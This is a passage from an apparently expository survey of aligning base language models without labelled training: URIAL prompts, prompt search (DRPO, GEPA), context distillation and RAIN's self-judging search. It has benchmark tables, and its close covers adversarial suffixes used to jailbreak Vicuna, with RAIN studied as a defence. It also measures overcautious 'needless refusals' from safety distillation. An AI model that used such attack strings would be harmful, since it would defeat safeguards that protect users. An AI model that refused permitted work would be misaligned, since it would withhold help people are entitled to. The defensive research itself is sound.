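|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | – | 4.33 | 4.37 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | – | 4.63 | 4.62 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.62 | 4.74 | – | 4.67 |

With three examples, URIAL came close to Meta's RLHF model at 7 billion parameters and slightly passed it at 70 billion. It also beat Mistral's instruction-tuned model. Much of this performance comes from the style of the example answers. Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 with three ordinary examples that had plain answers, and 3.72 with three retrieved examples. People compared answers to 100 of the instructions and mostly saw no difference. They called 71% of the Mistral comparisons a tie, preferring URIAL in 20% and the tuned model in 9%.

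However, the test suits the prompt rather well, because the prompt tells the model to give structured, detailed answers in an engaging tone, and the judge scores clarity, depth and engagement. Raghavendra and colleagues' arithmetic experiment showed that a judge can strongly favour an assistant's manner over a correct answer. Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for training. They expect that coding, mathematics and agents that act over many steps may still need training.

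Adding five more examples made little difference to the average scores. For Llama-2-7B, they raised the safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 but lowered every other score. One of the added examples was about safety, and the rest covered mathematics, coding, poetry and giving instructions.

### Does the prompt need a refusal?

Askell's prompt reduced harmful behaviour even though it contained no example of a refusal. URIAL's one-example version, which keeps only the energy question, had a similar effect. It raised Llama-2-70B's safety score from 1.50 with the bare template to 4.88. The written instruction explicitly mentions harmful content, which may explain part of the increase.

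Smaller models depend more on having a refusal among the prompt's examples. *RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared a prompt of three informative examples with one that replaced the third with a refusal. With GPT-4o as the judge, the refusal raised the safety score of Llama-2-7B from 2.81 to 4.45 and that of Mistral-7B from 4.13 to 4.89. An early 7-billion-parameter OLMo model went from 1.79 to 2.69, which is still poor. The answers also lost some depth, with Mistral's depth score falling from 4.42 to 4.16. A prompt with room for only three examples therefore involves a trade-off between informative answers and cautious ones.

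Hua and colleagues also measured the effect of style more directly by having GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 20 informative examples to be longer, warmer and divided into an introduction, steps and a summary. Each original example raised the base model's average score by 0.18 points, compared with 1.02 after rewriting.

### A harder test

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared URIAL with developers' tuned models on MT-Bench. This test has 80 demanding questions in areas such as coding, mathematics, writing and role-play, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores both answers from 1 to 10. The examples in the paper's version of URIAL cover renewable energy, an arithmetic problem and how to deep-fry a turkey. None shows a refusal, which matters little here because MT-Bench does not test safety.

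In this table, each cell gives URIAL's score first and the tuned model's score second.

| Base model | First answer | Follow-up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

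The original finding mostly holds up for the two models in the top rows, which Lin and colleagues had tested. URIAL is slightly ahead on first answers and slightly behind overall. It falls well short on the other three models. Meta's tuned 70-billion-parameter model improved by 1.54 points between Llama 2 and Llama 3, while the base model with URIAL got worse. A better base model evidently doesn't guarantee a better assistant under the same prompt. One possible reason is that Lin and colleagues developed the prompt on the older models.

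The gap also depends on the subject. Llama-3.1-8B with URIAL scored 9.00 on humanities questions, not far behind the tuned model's 9.80, but in mathematics it scored 3.25 against 6.50. Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar split between style and reasoning in their training experiments.

### How much of the gain comes from the prompt?

Zhao and colleagues tested which elements of URIAL matter. One is the choice of decoding settings, which are separate from the prompt. Lin and colleagues had used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, with a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. With these settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on MT-Bench's first questions. Adding URIAL raised the score only to 7.00.

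The bare model did much worse at higher temperatures, which make improbable tokens more likely. If 1% of sampled tokens were bad enough to ruin an answer, a 250-token answer would have only an 8% chance of avoiding them all. With URIAL, the model still performed well at most settings, but not at temperature 1 when sampling from the whole vocabulary. The tuned model performed well at every setting. So one benefit of labelled training is that the model still writes well when sampling is unrestricted. The repetition penalty also resembles one of Hewitt and colleagues' three hand-written rules.

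The examples do appear to matter. Zhao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4-Turbo's and corrects for length. The Mistral model won 2.9% of comparisons without examples, 8.2% with URIAL and 12.5% with three random examples from a high-quality dataset. Direct comparison with a strong model seems to show differences that are less visible in scores out of ten.

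The written instruction made no clear difference on MT-Bench, with or without examples alongside it. The examples did, and Zhao and colleagues changed them in several ways to see why. These are scores for first answers:

| Content of the three examples | Mistral-7B v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
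| Correct answers, each under the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Random answers from the same subject area | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Random answers from other subject areas | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

The bare Mistral model scored 6.52 here and 6.61 in the decoding test, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little. Answers without questions worked almost as well as complete question-and-answer pairs. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' result with response tuning, which also left out the questions.

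Examples that pair questions with the wrong answers are worse than no examples, probably because they show the model a document in which replies are unrelated to the questions. The harm grows with the number of examples. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 with six correct pairs, but 2.13 when each of the six answers was under the wrong question (the lowest possible score is 1). In earlier findings on classification, by contrast, examples with random labels worked nearly as well as correct ones.

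### Follow-up questions and longer prompts

GPT-4-Base with URIAL is 1 point behind the tuned GPT-4 on first answers and 4 points behind on follow-ups. URIAL's examples all end after one answer, so they don't show how to continue a conversation. For Mistral-7B v0.2, URIAL lowered the follow-up score from 5.68 with no prompt to 5.55.

Zhao and colleagues added a second exchange to each of the three examples. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44 and also improved its score for first answers, but it raised Mistral's follow-up score by only 0.13. Adding three more two-turn examples under a separate heading brought the follow-up scores to 6.71 for Llama and 6.31 for Mistral, and adding six gave no further gain. As with LIMA, a few longer dialogues were enough to help, but even with the best of these prompts Llama-3.1-8B averaged 6.97, about a point below the tuned model.

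Zhao and colleagues lengthened the prompt with random examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers written by GPT-4-Turbo. Scores for first answers rose until the prompt held between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off. Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse with more than 100. Scores for follow-up answers fell as the number of single-turn examples grew, and eventually dropped below those of the bare model.

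Adding more examples can keep helping when a task has many specific details to convey. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. The model was near chance with one to five examples per category and was still improving between 50 and 70. Conveying an assistant's general manner takes far fewer examples, and adding more of the same kind helps little.

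Prompts like URIAL also don't improve a model that has already had labelled training. On the tuned version of Mistral-7B v0.2, URIAL lowered the first-answer score from 7.92 to 7.58 and the follow-up score from 7.18 to 6.48.

### The same examples in a prompt or in training

A commercial chat model differs from URIAL both in having new weights and in being trained on far more data, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of either difference. Zhao and colleagues separated these effects by using the same SkillMix examples for prompting and instruction tuning. The prompts contained from 3 examples up to as many as fit in the model's input, about 50 for Mistral and 250 for Llama. Instruction tuning used from 3 to 4,000 examples.

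For Mistral-7B v0.2, prompting and training scored almost the same on first answers with up to about 50 examples, and training scored higher with more. Llama-3.1-8B did better with prompting with 3 to 30 examples, and training needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt. Someone with only a couple of dozen good examples therefore loses little on single questions by putting them in a prompt instead of training on them.

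On follow-up questions, however, training on single-turn examples improved the answers, while putting the same examples in a prompt made them worse. With enough training data, Mistral nearly matched its developer's tuned model on these questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prompted model copies the style of its examples too closely, including their single-turn form.

On 25 SkillMix answers, URIAL changed the base model's next-token probabilities for the first few tokens, after which the difference was close to zero. Training on only three examples produced a difference that lasted throughout the answer. So the prompt mostly starts the answer in the right way and the base model continues from there, whereas training changes how the model writes in general.

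In *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) turned this pattern into a method called PICA. They found that examples mainly affect the separator tokens between question and answer and the first tokens of the answer. PICA therefore generates ten tokens with the examples in place and then deletes the examples. To keep some of their influence, it copies the separator tokens' early-layer activations from when the examples were present. They found that this worked better than keeping the examples throughout and cut generation time by a factor of up to 5.45. They measured speed on answers of 4,096 tokens, far longer than most replies, so the saving in ordinary use is probably smaller.

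### Is this "little prompt engineering"?

Three examples and a paragraph of instructions are very little text, but someone still has to choose and write them. If small changes to the wording ruined the result, the prompt's length would understate the trial and error needed to write it.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the choice of examples matters by replacing all three with different ones. Mistral-7B averaged 4.64 with the new examples and 4.63 with the originals, so the particular questions don't seem to matter much. However, they tried only one alternative set on one model, and the same team prepared both sets, so the result is weak evidence of how well a less careful writer's examples would work.

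Zhao and colleagues tested this more broadly by drawing examples at random. Three random SkillMix examples matched URIAL on Mistral and beat it on Llama-3.1-8B, while three from Evol-Instruct, an older and less polished dataset, did worse than URIAL. In Hua and colleagues' experiments, carefully selected examples were only a little better than random ones once GPT-4o had rewritten both in the preferred style, with average gains over the bare model of 1.53 and 1.43 points. The examples thus seem to need good answers but not careful selection.

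The good answers in these prompts mostly came from models that had already been through labelled training. GPT-4-Turbo wrote SkillMix, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote Han's examples, and Lin and colleagues modelled URIAL's style on ChatGPT and GPT-4. The prompts therefore rely on earlier annotation, though they need no new annotation. Askell and colleagues' prompt is the best evidence that this reliance isn't essential. Two people wrote it without a finished assistant to copy, although it was about seven times as long as URIAL.

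Formatting details that don't affect a tuned model can change how a base model responds. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares 120 base models with their aligned versions on predicting decisions. The base models put about 90% of their probability on valid decisions when the prompt ended in a structured data format, but below 10% when the ending was plainer. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a small Qwen3 base model produced gibberish when the prompt used the chat format's special markers, while a plain line introducing the question worked well enough for the experiment. Even a short prompt may therefore need its layout tested on each new base model.

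### Base models of 2025 and 2026

Newer base models may be easier to prompt. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compares selected outputs from two model families. Qwen3 base models, released in 2025, tended to write orderly answers with numbered steps and a consistent persona, while the older Llama 3 base models often repeated definitions or echoed the prompt. This comparison rests on impressions, not scores. Instruction data in pre-training may explain the difference, since a model that has seen such data has already been trained on many pages that look like URIAL's examples.

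Researchers now often test what a base model can do by giving it a few examples. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) does this because base models don't reliably follow a bare instruction. One of its tasks is to write a list of 20 draws from a given probability distribution. With a single worked example, a base model came within 0.20 of the target on all five distributions tested, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The tuned model came within 0.10 on all five, so the base model could do the task, but less precisely.

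Training still does better than prompting where answers are easy to check. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) tests base models on 11 tasks that the tuned models had not been trained on. The base models received four correctly answered examples of each task, which should have favoured them, but they still scored below the best training method for every model and on every measure.

None of these experiments repeats Zhao and colleagues' comparison on the strongest recent systems. Doing so would require access to the base models. Zhao and colleagues could test GPT-4-Base only because OpenAI gave them access through a programme for researchers, and they compared it with a tuned model from March 2023.

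## Can the prompt be found automatically or stored in the weights?

Without automation, someone has to write a prompt and test it on each new base model. The model also has to process the prompt with every question. Automatic prompt optimization reduces the manual work by having software write and test prompts. Context distillation removes the need to process the prompt each time by training the model to behave as if the prompt were there.

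### How DRPO searches for a prompt

*Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (Singla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a search method called DRPO. Its prompts, like URIAL's, consist of example answers and a written instruction, the system prompt. The search uses the model to be aligned, an evaluator that scores text, and an optimizer that rewrites it.

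DRPO improves the examples first. It starts with 16 questions and draft answers, half about harmful requests and half about ordinary ones. For each question, the evaluator picks two to five criteria from a list of 14, such as factuality, depth, empathy and admitting limitations, and it can propose new ones. It then scores the answer from 1 to 5 on each criterion. The reward is the average score:

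$$R_q(a) = \frac{s_1(a) + s_2(a) + \dots + s_n(a)}{n}$$

In this formula, $a$ is the answer to question $q$, $n$ is the number of criteria the evaluator chose for that question, and $s_1(a)$ to $s_n(a)$ are the scores on those criteria. The optimizer uses the scores and comments to rewrite the answer, and this repeats five times. The finished examples can be used with any model.

The search for a system prompt is run separately for each model and starts from "You are a helpful assistant." At each of 20 steps, the model answers a new test question under each candidate prompt, along with the two finished examples most similar to the question. The evaluator scores the answers, and the optimizer writes three new versions of each candidate. Beam search keeps the best two prompts for the next step.

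Suppose the test question is about today's news and the model invents some. The evaluator might choose three criteria and score the answer 3 for helpfulness, 2 for factuality and 1 for limitations, for a reward of 2. The optimizer then adds a line to the prompt about information the model cannot access. The final prompt for Mistral-7B includes the line "You do not have access to the internet or real-time data", but the optimizer's instructions already call for a mention of missing internet access. The Mistral prompt's advice to avoid repetition is a better example of adaptation. GPT-3.5-turbo doesn't have a problem with repetition, and its prompt warns against jargon instead.

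With these settings, one search tests 120 prompts. It takes about 260 calls to the evaluator and optimizer and 120 answers from the model, but the search only has to be run once per model.

### What the search achieved

Singla and colleagues tested DRPO on the 800 ordinary instructions in just-eval-instruct, the set Lin and colleagues built for URIAL. A newer and stricter version of GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, so the numbers aren't comparable with the earlier URIAL results. The table gives the average over helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement.

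| Model | Base, basic prompt | Base, URIAL | Base, DRPO | Tuned, basic prompt | Tuned, DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.10 | 3.56 | 4.06 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Llama-2-70B | 2.02 | 3.97 | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.83 | – | 3.88 | 4.07 | 4.40 |

The dash replaces a score that is probably a copying error. In both the preprint and the conference version, the URIAL scores for the Llama-3-8B base model match those for Mistral's tuned model to two decimal places in all five categories.

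With DRPO prompts, the Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B base models outperform their tuned versions, but the Llama-3-8B base model does not, although the abstract says that DRPO enables base models to outperform their tuned counterparts. Only the base models have the better prompt in this comparison. When both versions have DRPO prompts, the tuned version ties with the base model for Mistral and outperforms it for both Llamas. About two thirds of the Mistral base model's lead in the first comparison comes from depth and engagement, which depend heavily on style.

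The search for a system prompt contributed little of this gain. With the improved examples but only a basic system prompt, the Mistral base model scored 4.04, compared with 4.06 for the full method, and Llama-2-70B scored 4.17 instead of 4.23. Without the examples, Llama-2-70B fell to 3.63. Hua and colleagues' rewriting experiment also found that the answers in the examples account for most of the benefit. The choice of search method mattered little too. On the tuned Mistral model, beam search scored 4.06, and both random sampling and keeping a single candidate scored 4.02.

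Choosing criteria to suit each question helped when rewriting the examples. With a fixed list of criteria, the tuned Mistral model's score fell from 4.06 to 3.86. The fixed list included the qualities that the test measures, so matching the test alone doesn't explain the advantage of the flexible criteria.

### What "no human supervision" means here

Singla and colleagues describe DRPO as working without additional training or human supervision, which is accurate only in the narrow sense that nobody labels new answers during the search. GPT-4-turbo acts as both evaluator and optimizer, and their results table marks GPT-4 as a model that has had instruction tuning or RLHF, so its judgements of a good answer draw on earlier human labels. People also wrote the 14 criteria and the optimizer's detailed instructions, and the team read the finished prompts to check for problems. "Self-alignment"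 is also a loose term here, because a stronger, already aligned model corrects a weaker one. Singla and colleagues leave open whether an open model could replace GPT-4.

Related methods rewrite the user's question and leave the system prompt alone. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models given rewritten questions could outperform the same models trained with PPO or DPO. *P-Aligner* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to do the rewriting, using GPT-4's rewrites and a reward model's scores for the resulting answers. Adding this small model to a Llama-3.1-8B base model that already had the URIAL prompt raised the share of answers that beat GPT-4o's from 23% to 40% on one set of everyday instructions, but the share stayed at 5% on another. This approach also moves the labelled judgement into the helper models.

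### Prompt search compared with reinforcement learning

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompt search directly with reinforcement learning. The GEPA method runs a prompt on a few training questions and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. A language model uses this record to identify what went wrong and propose a new prompt. GEPA keeps the new prompt if it scores better on the same questions.

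GEPA and DRPO differ in which prompts they develop further. GEPA keeps every prompt that is the best so far on at least one validation question, unless another prompt dominates it. The more questions a prompt leads on, the more often GEPA picks it. GEPA can therefore keep a prompt that has one useful idea but a poor average score. This rule raised the average score across four tasks by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 5.1 points for a beam search with four candidates.

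The comparison method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, which had already been post-trained. GRPO changed the model's weights, while GEPA changed only the prompts.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
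| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
| Delegating a task without leaking private data (PUPA) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (scored runs of the system) per task, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GEPA used most of its rollouts to choose between prompts, and needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best results.

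GEPA's largest gains came on tasks where a written rule can help a lot. For HotpotQA, its prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini included the rule that the second search should look for facts missing from the first set of documents, not repeat the question. It is harder to write a rule that makes a model better at competition mathematics, where GRPO outperformed GEPA. This explanation fits the earlier estimates of how little information a prompt can hold, though six tasks are too few to establish it.

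These results don't show that prompt search can replace RLHF. GEPA needs a score for each training run, which here came from known answers or other task-specific checks, and nobody tested whether it could turn a base model into an assistant. Prompt search can also find bad prompts. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the goal, GEPA found an instruction that described the task correctly but was padded with trivia about honey and dolphins, and it cut GPT-5 Mini's AIME score from 76% to 10%.

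### Training a model to do without its prompt

Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation to keep the effect of their 4,600-word prompt without processing it for every conversation. Training the model on the text of the prompt would not have the same effect. They illustrate this with a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63. Given this prompt, a model predicts that 64 comes next. Fine-tuning the model on the list would not make it likely to begin a new text with 64, although it would learn to continue the pattern if someone starts counting.

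In context distillation, a frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the prompt $C$ followed by some text $X$. The model in training, the student, reads only $X$. Training minimises the difference between their next-token probabilities:

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ is the teacher and $p_\theta$ is the student. The text can come from the original pre-training data, so the method needs no new answers or labels. The teacher also gives a probability for every possible next token, which carries far more information than a single correct token.

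The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of Askell and colleagues' tests, and wrote about as little toxic text. Crowd workers preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation made the model slightly worse.

Matching the output probabilities doesn't guarantee that the model works in the same way internally. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) therefore trained models to match the activations that examples in a prompt produce, then fine-tuned them on the correct answers. With four examples of film-review sentiment, a Qwen3 base model reached 90.4% accuracy this way, compared with 65.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.4% with the examples in its prompt. The tests covered classification, mathematics and science questions, but not open conversation.

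### Learning from the student's own answers

Many versions of context distillation train the student on text that the teacher wrote, but in use the student continues its own text, including its mistakes. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains that the student can therefore reach partial answers it never saw in training. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answers while the teacher, which is given the prompt, scores each token.

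Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big) \right]$$

The student $\pi_\theta$ sees the question $x$, while the teacher $\pi_T$ also sees the prompt $c$. The student now comes first inside the KL term, which changes what training penalises. Suppose the teacher splits its probability almost evenly between two refusals and gives 0.1% to a harmful answer. One student uses the first refusal 98% of the time and gives the harmful answer 0.1% of the time. Another uses each refusal 40% of the time and gives the harmful answer 20% of the time. With Askell and colleagues' order of the terms, the second student has the lower loss (0.22 against 1.29) because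 it covers both refusals. With the order reversed, the first student has the lower loss (0.60 against 0.88) because the second is heavily penalised for an answer that the teacher almost never gives.

Ye and colleagues distilled two system prompts, one for medical exam questions and one for judging whether a statement breaks safety rules. Training took 50 steps of 128 questions each. The table shows accuracy in percent.

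| Model and task | No prompt | With prompt | Distilled, teacher's text | Distilled, student's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

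The distilled models outperformed the prompt they were trained to replace. In related experiments on mathematics and games, Ye and colleagues attribute this to practice, since the student trains on many questions that the prompted model never saw. Training works less well when the teacher keeps changing. A smaller Qwen model reached 50.0% medical accuracy when it served as its own teacher throughout training, compared with 56.8% with a frozen teacher. Ye and colleagues note that using a running average of the student's weights as the teacher can reduce this instability. All these models were already instruction-tuned, so the results show that training can store a specialised prompt, but not that it can turn a base model into an assistant.

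### Storing a written policy

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to safety policies, which organisations often publish before anyone has collected training examples. A strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it. PolicyAlign keeps the requests for which the policy changes the model's answer most, then distils the model's behaviour with the policy into the model without it.

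On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average score for unsafe responses fell from 31.5 to 19.3 with the policy in the prompt and to 7.0 after distillation. Reinforcement learning with a reward model given the policy reached 7.5. On a test of needless refusals, where higher is better, the original model scored 94.4, the distilled model 88.8 and the reinforcement-learning model 82.0. Prompting with the policy worked well against plain harmful requests but poorly against disguised ones, which account for nearly all the difference.

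Distillation can also exaggerate caution. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (2026) finds that a set of written principles can push the teacher towards short, overly conservative answers, and that the reversed KL term then narrows the student's answers further. It proposes fine-tuning the teacher before distillation. *EOPSA* (2026) instead varies the teacher's hint by request, telling it to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones fully, without disclaimers. This requires knowing which training requests are harmful, so the data still needs some labelling.

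Prompt search and distillation can also be combined. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) searches for the added text that most often turns a model's unsafe answers into safe ones, then distils its effect into the model. This gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on text written by the teacher. The changes were concentrated near the early tokens where the model begins to comply or refuse. Lin and colleagues had similarly found that base and aligned models differ most at the start of an answer. *P^2O* (2026) uses a similar combination in reinforcement learning. On hard problems, the model answers with an optimised template in its prompt, and training then makes the successful answers more likely for the question without the template.

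Once a prompt has been stored in the weights, adding it back to the input can make the model less accurate. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of models and tasks and found that restoring the prompt after distillation lowered accuracy in eight, often by turning correct answers into wrong ones. The standard loss trains the student only on inputs without the prompt, so it doesn't constrain the student's behaviour when the prompt is present. The paper adds a second KL term that keeps the student's output with the prompt close to its output without it. This reduced the share of correct answers overturned in 12 of the 14 cases, and by an average of 7.2 percentage points across all 14.

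## Can a frozen model judge and correct its own answers as it writes?

Prompts and distillation are applied before the model begins an answer. In ordinary generation, the model then adds tokens without going back, and each new token has to follow from the earlier ones, so an answer that opens with "Sure, here is how" tends to continue that way. A frozen model can instead write part of an answer, judge it (called self-evaluation), and return to an earlier point if it judges that part to be bad. This takes extra computation for every answer, and the result depends on how well the model judges its own text.

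### How RAIN searches

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a search procedure called rewindable auto-regressive inference. The user supplies a question for the model to answer about its own text. For safety, the question is whether the assistant's response is "harmless" or "harmful". The text scores +1 if the model picks "harmless" and −1 if it picks "harmful". Some models tend to pick option A whatever it contains, so RAIN runs the question twice, with the options swapped the second time, and averages the scores. If the model picks A both times, the text gets a neutral score of 0.

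The possible continuations form a tree. Its root is the user's question plus any part of the answer that is already final. Each branch is a phrase of a few tokens sampled from the model, and further phrases branch off from it. RAIN keeps three numbers for each phrase $X$: its probability $p(X)$ given the text before it, the number of visits $n(X)$ it has had, and its value $v(X)$, the average score of the judged texts that contain it at that point. One round of the search goes as follows:

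1. Start at the root and choose a phrase at each fork until a branch ends.
2. Have the model judge the text up to that point.
3. Use the score to update the value and visit count of every phrase on the path.
4. Sample new phrases to extend the branch, then return to the root.

At each fork, RAIN chooses the phrase with the highest total of

$$v(X) + c\,p(X)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(X)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of visits to all phrases at that fork, and Li and colleagues set $c$ to 2. The first term favours phrases that have led to text that scored well, and the second favours phrases that have high probability under the model but few visits so far. The search stops when the most-visited phrase at the root has a high enough value, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. RAIN then makes that phrase final and starts a new search from there.

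To save rounds, RAIN also passes part of each score to alternative phrases with a similar meaning. It measures similarity with Sentence-BERT, a small separate model. Li and colleagues call the frozen model's capacity for alignment "entirely self-contained". This is slightly too strong because RAIN relies on Sentence-BERT, although Sentence-BERT does not judge harm.

### One search step with two phrases

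Suppose someone asks how to get through a neighbour's locked door, and the model samples two opening phrases. "First, find a" has probability 0.6 and "I can't help" has probability 0.1. Before any visits both totals are zero, so RAIN tries the more probable phrase. The model judges it harmful, which gives it a value of −1 and one visit. Leaving out the similarity adjustment, the totals for the next round are:

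- "First, find a": $-1 + 2 \times 0.6 \times \frac{1}{2} = -0.4$
- "I can't help": $0 + 2 \times 0.1 \times \frac{1}{1} = 0.2$

The search therefore switches to the refusal, even though the model assigned it a sixth of the probability. If the model judges the refusal harmless, its total rises to 1.14, compared with −0.15 for the other phrase, and the search continues from the refusal.

A wrong judgement in the first round would have reversed this result, because the judgement's score is the only part of the formula that carries information about harm. With a score of +1, "First, find a" would have had a total of 1.6, and the search would have gone on to write the instructions.

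### What RAIN achieved

Li and colleagues tested base models on questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset that tend to draw out harmful answers. GPT-4 classified each answer as harmless or harmful. The table also shows how often each model's self-evaluation agreed with GPT-4, and the result when the model picked the best of 500 complete samples. A dash means the team did not report a result.

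| Base model | Self-evaluation accuracy | Harmless, ordinary generation | Harmless, best of 500 | Harmless, RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 61% | 91.1% | – | 98.3% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |

RAIN reduced LLaMA 30B's share of harmful answers from 17.8% to 3.0%. Helpfulness held steady in large models and dropped slightly in small ones. When asked how to crash a plane into a skyscraper, a model generating normally recommended getting a pilot's licence and planning the route, but with RAIN it declined in one sentence.

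Ten people from outside the team also rated the LLaMA-2 13B answers, and judged 96.6% harmless with RAIN and 89.5% without it. GPT-4 rated slightly more of the answers harmless, but the gain from RAIN was the same size. On the three largest models, RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation, while generating the 500 samples took 500 times as long.

The team also trained LLaMA 30B with RLHF and with RLAIF, in which a model supplies the preference labels. They describe RAIN's harmlessness as "comparable, if not superior" to both. This is weak evidence that RAIN can replace labelled training, because the comparison covers only harmlessness, which a model can achieve by refusing to answer, and because the team compared RAIN with models they had trained themselves, not with established chat models.

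### Why the judge's accuracy matters most

Larger LLaMA models evaluated their own answers more accurately. In the first LLaMA family, self-evaluation accuracy was 52% at 7 billion parameters, 60% at 13 billion, 81% at 30 billion and 84% at 65 billion. LLaMA-2 went from 52% at 7 billion to 98% at 70 billion. Random guessing would be right about half the time on a two-option question. RAIN made no real difference to GPT-neo, an older family, at 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters.

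A search can partly make up for a poor judge by collecting many judgements, but the number needed grows very quickly as the judge's accuracy approaches chance. A majority vote of five independent judgements raises accuracy from 81% to 95%, but only from 52% to 54%. A judge with 52% accuracy would need about 1,700 independent judgements to reach 95%. RAIN's judgements are not independent, because one model makes them all about similar texts and is likely to repeat its mistakes.

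This helps explain why choosing among 500 samples did not improve LLaMA 7B's answers. Even at 30 billion parameters, this method worked less well than RAIN. Li and colleagues attribute this to the huge number of possible answers, which random sampling barely covers. Another likely reason is that picking the top score out of 500 favours answers the judge has wrongly rated highly, whereas RAIN averages the scores of several continuations.

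The judge's accuracy on this test doesn't fully predict the benefit. LLaMA-2 13B cut its harmful answers from 8.9% to 1.7% with a judge that was right only 61% of the time. The difficulty of the judgement also matters. On the task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone, RAIN raised LLaMA 7B's success rate from 62.1% to 82.1%, four times its gain on harmlessness. The team didn't measure the judge's accuracy on this task, but a small model can probably recognise a positive review more easily than a harmful answer.

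Truthfulness is a harder case, since a model that has learned a common misconception may also judge it to be true. On TruthfulQA, RAIN raised the share of truthful answers given by the chat version of LLaMA-2 13B from 69.2% to 74.1%.

Larger models also gained more protection against adversarial suffixes, strings of odd text that an attacker optimises to make a model comply. In tests on Vicuna, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, RAIN reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 72% at 7 billion parameters and from 94% to 19% at 33 billion. However, the attacker had optimised the suffixes against ordinary generation, and Li and colleagues don't claim that RAIN would withstand an attack designed for it.

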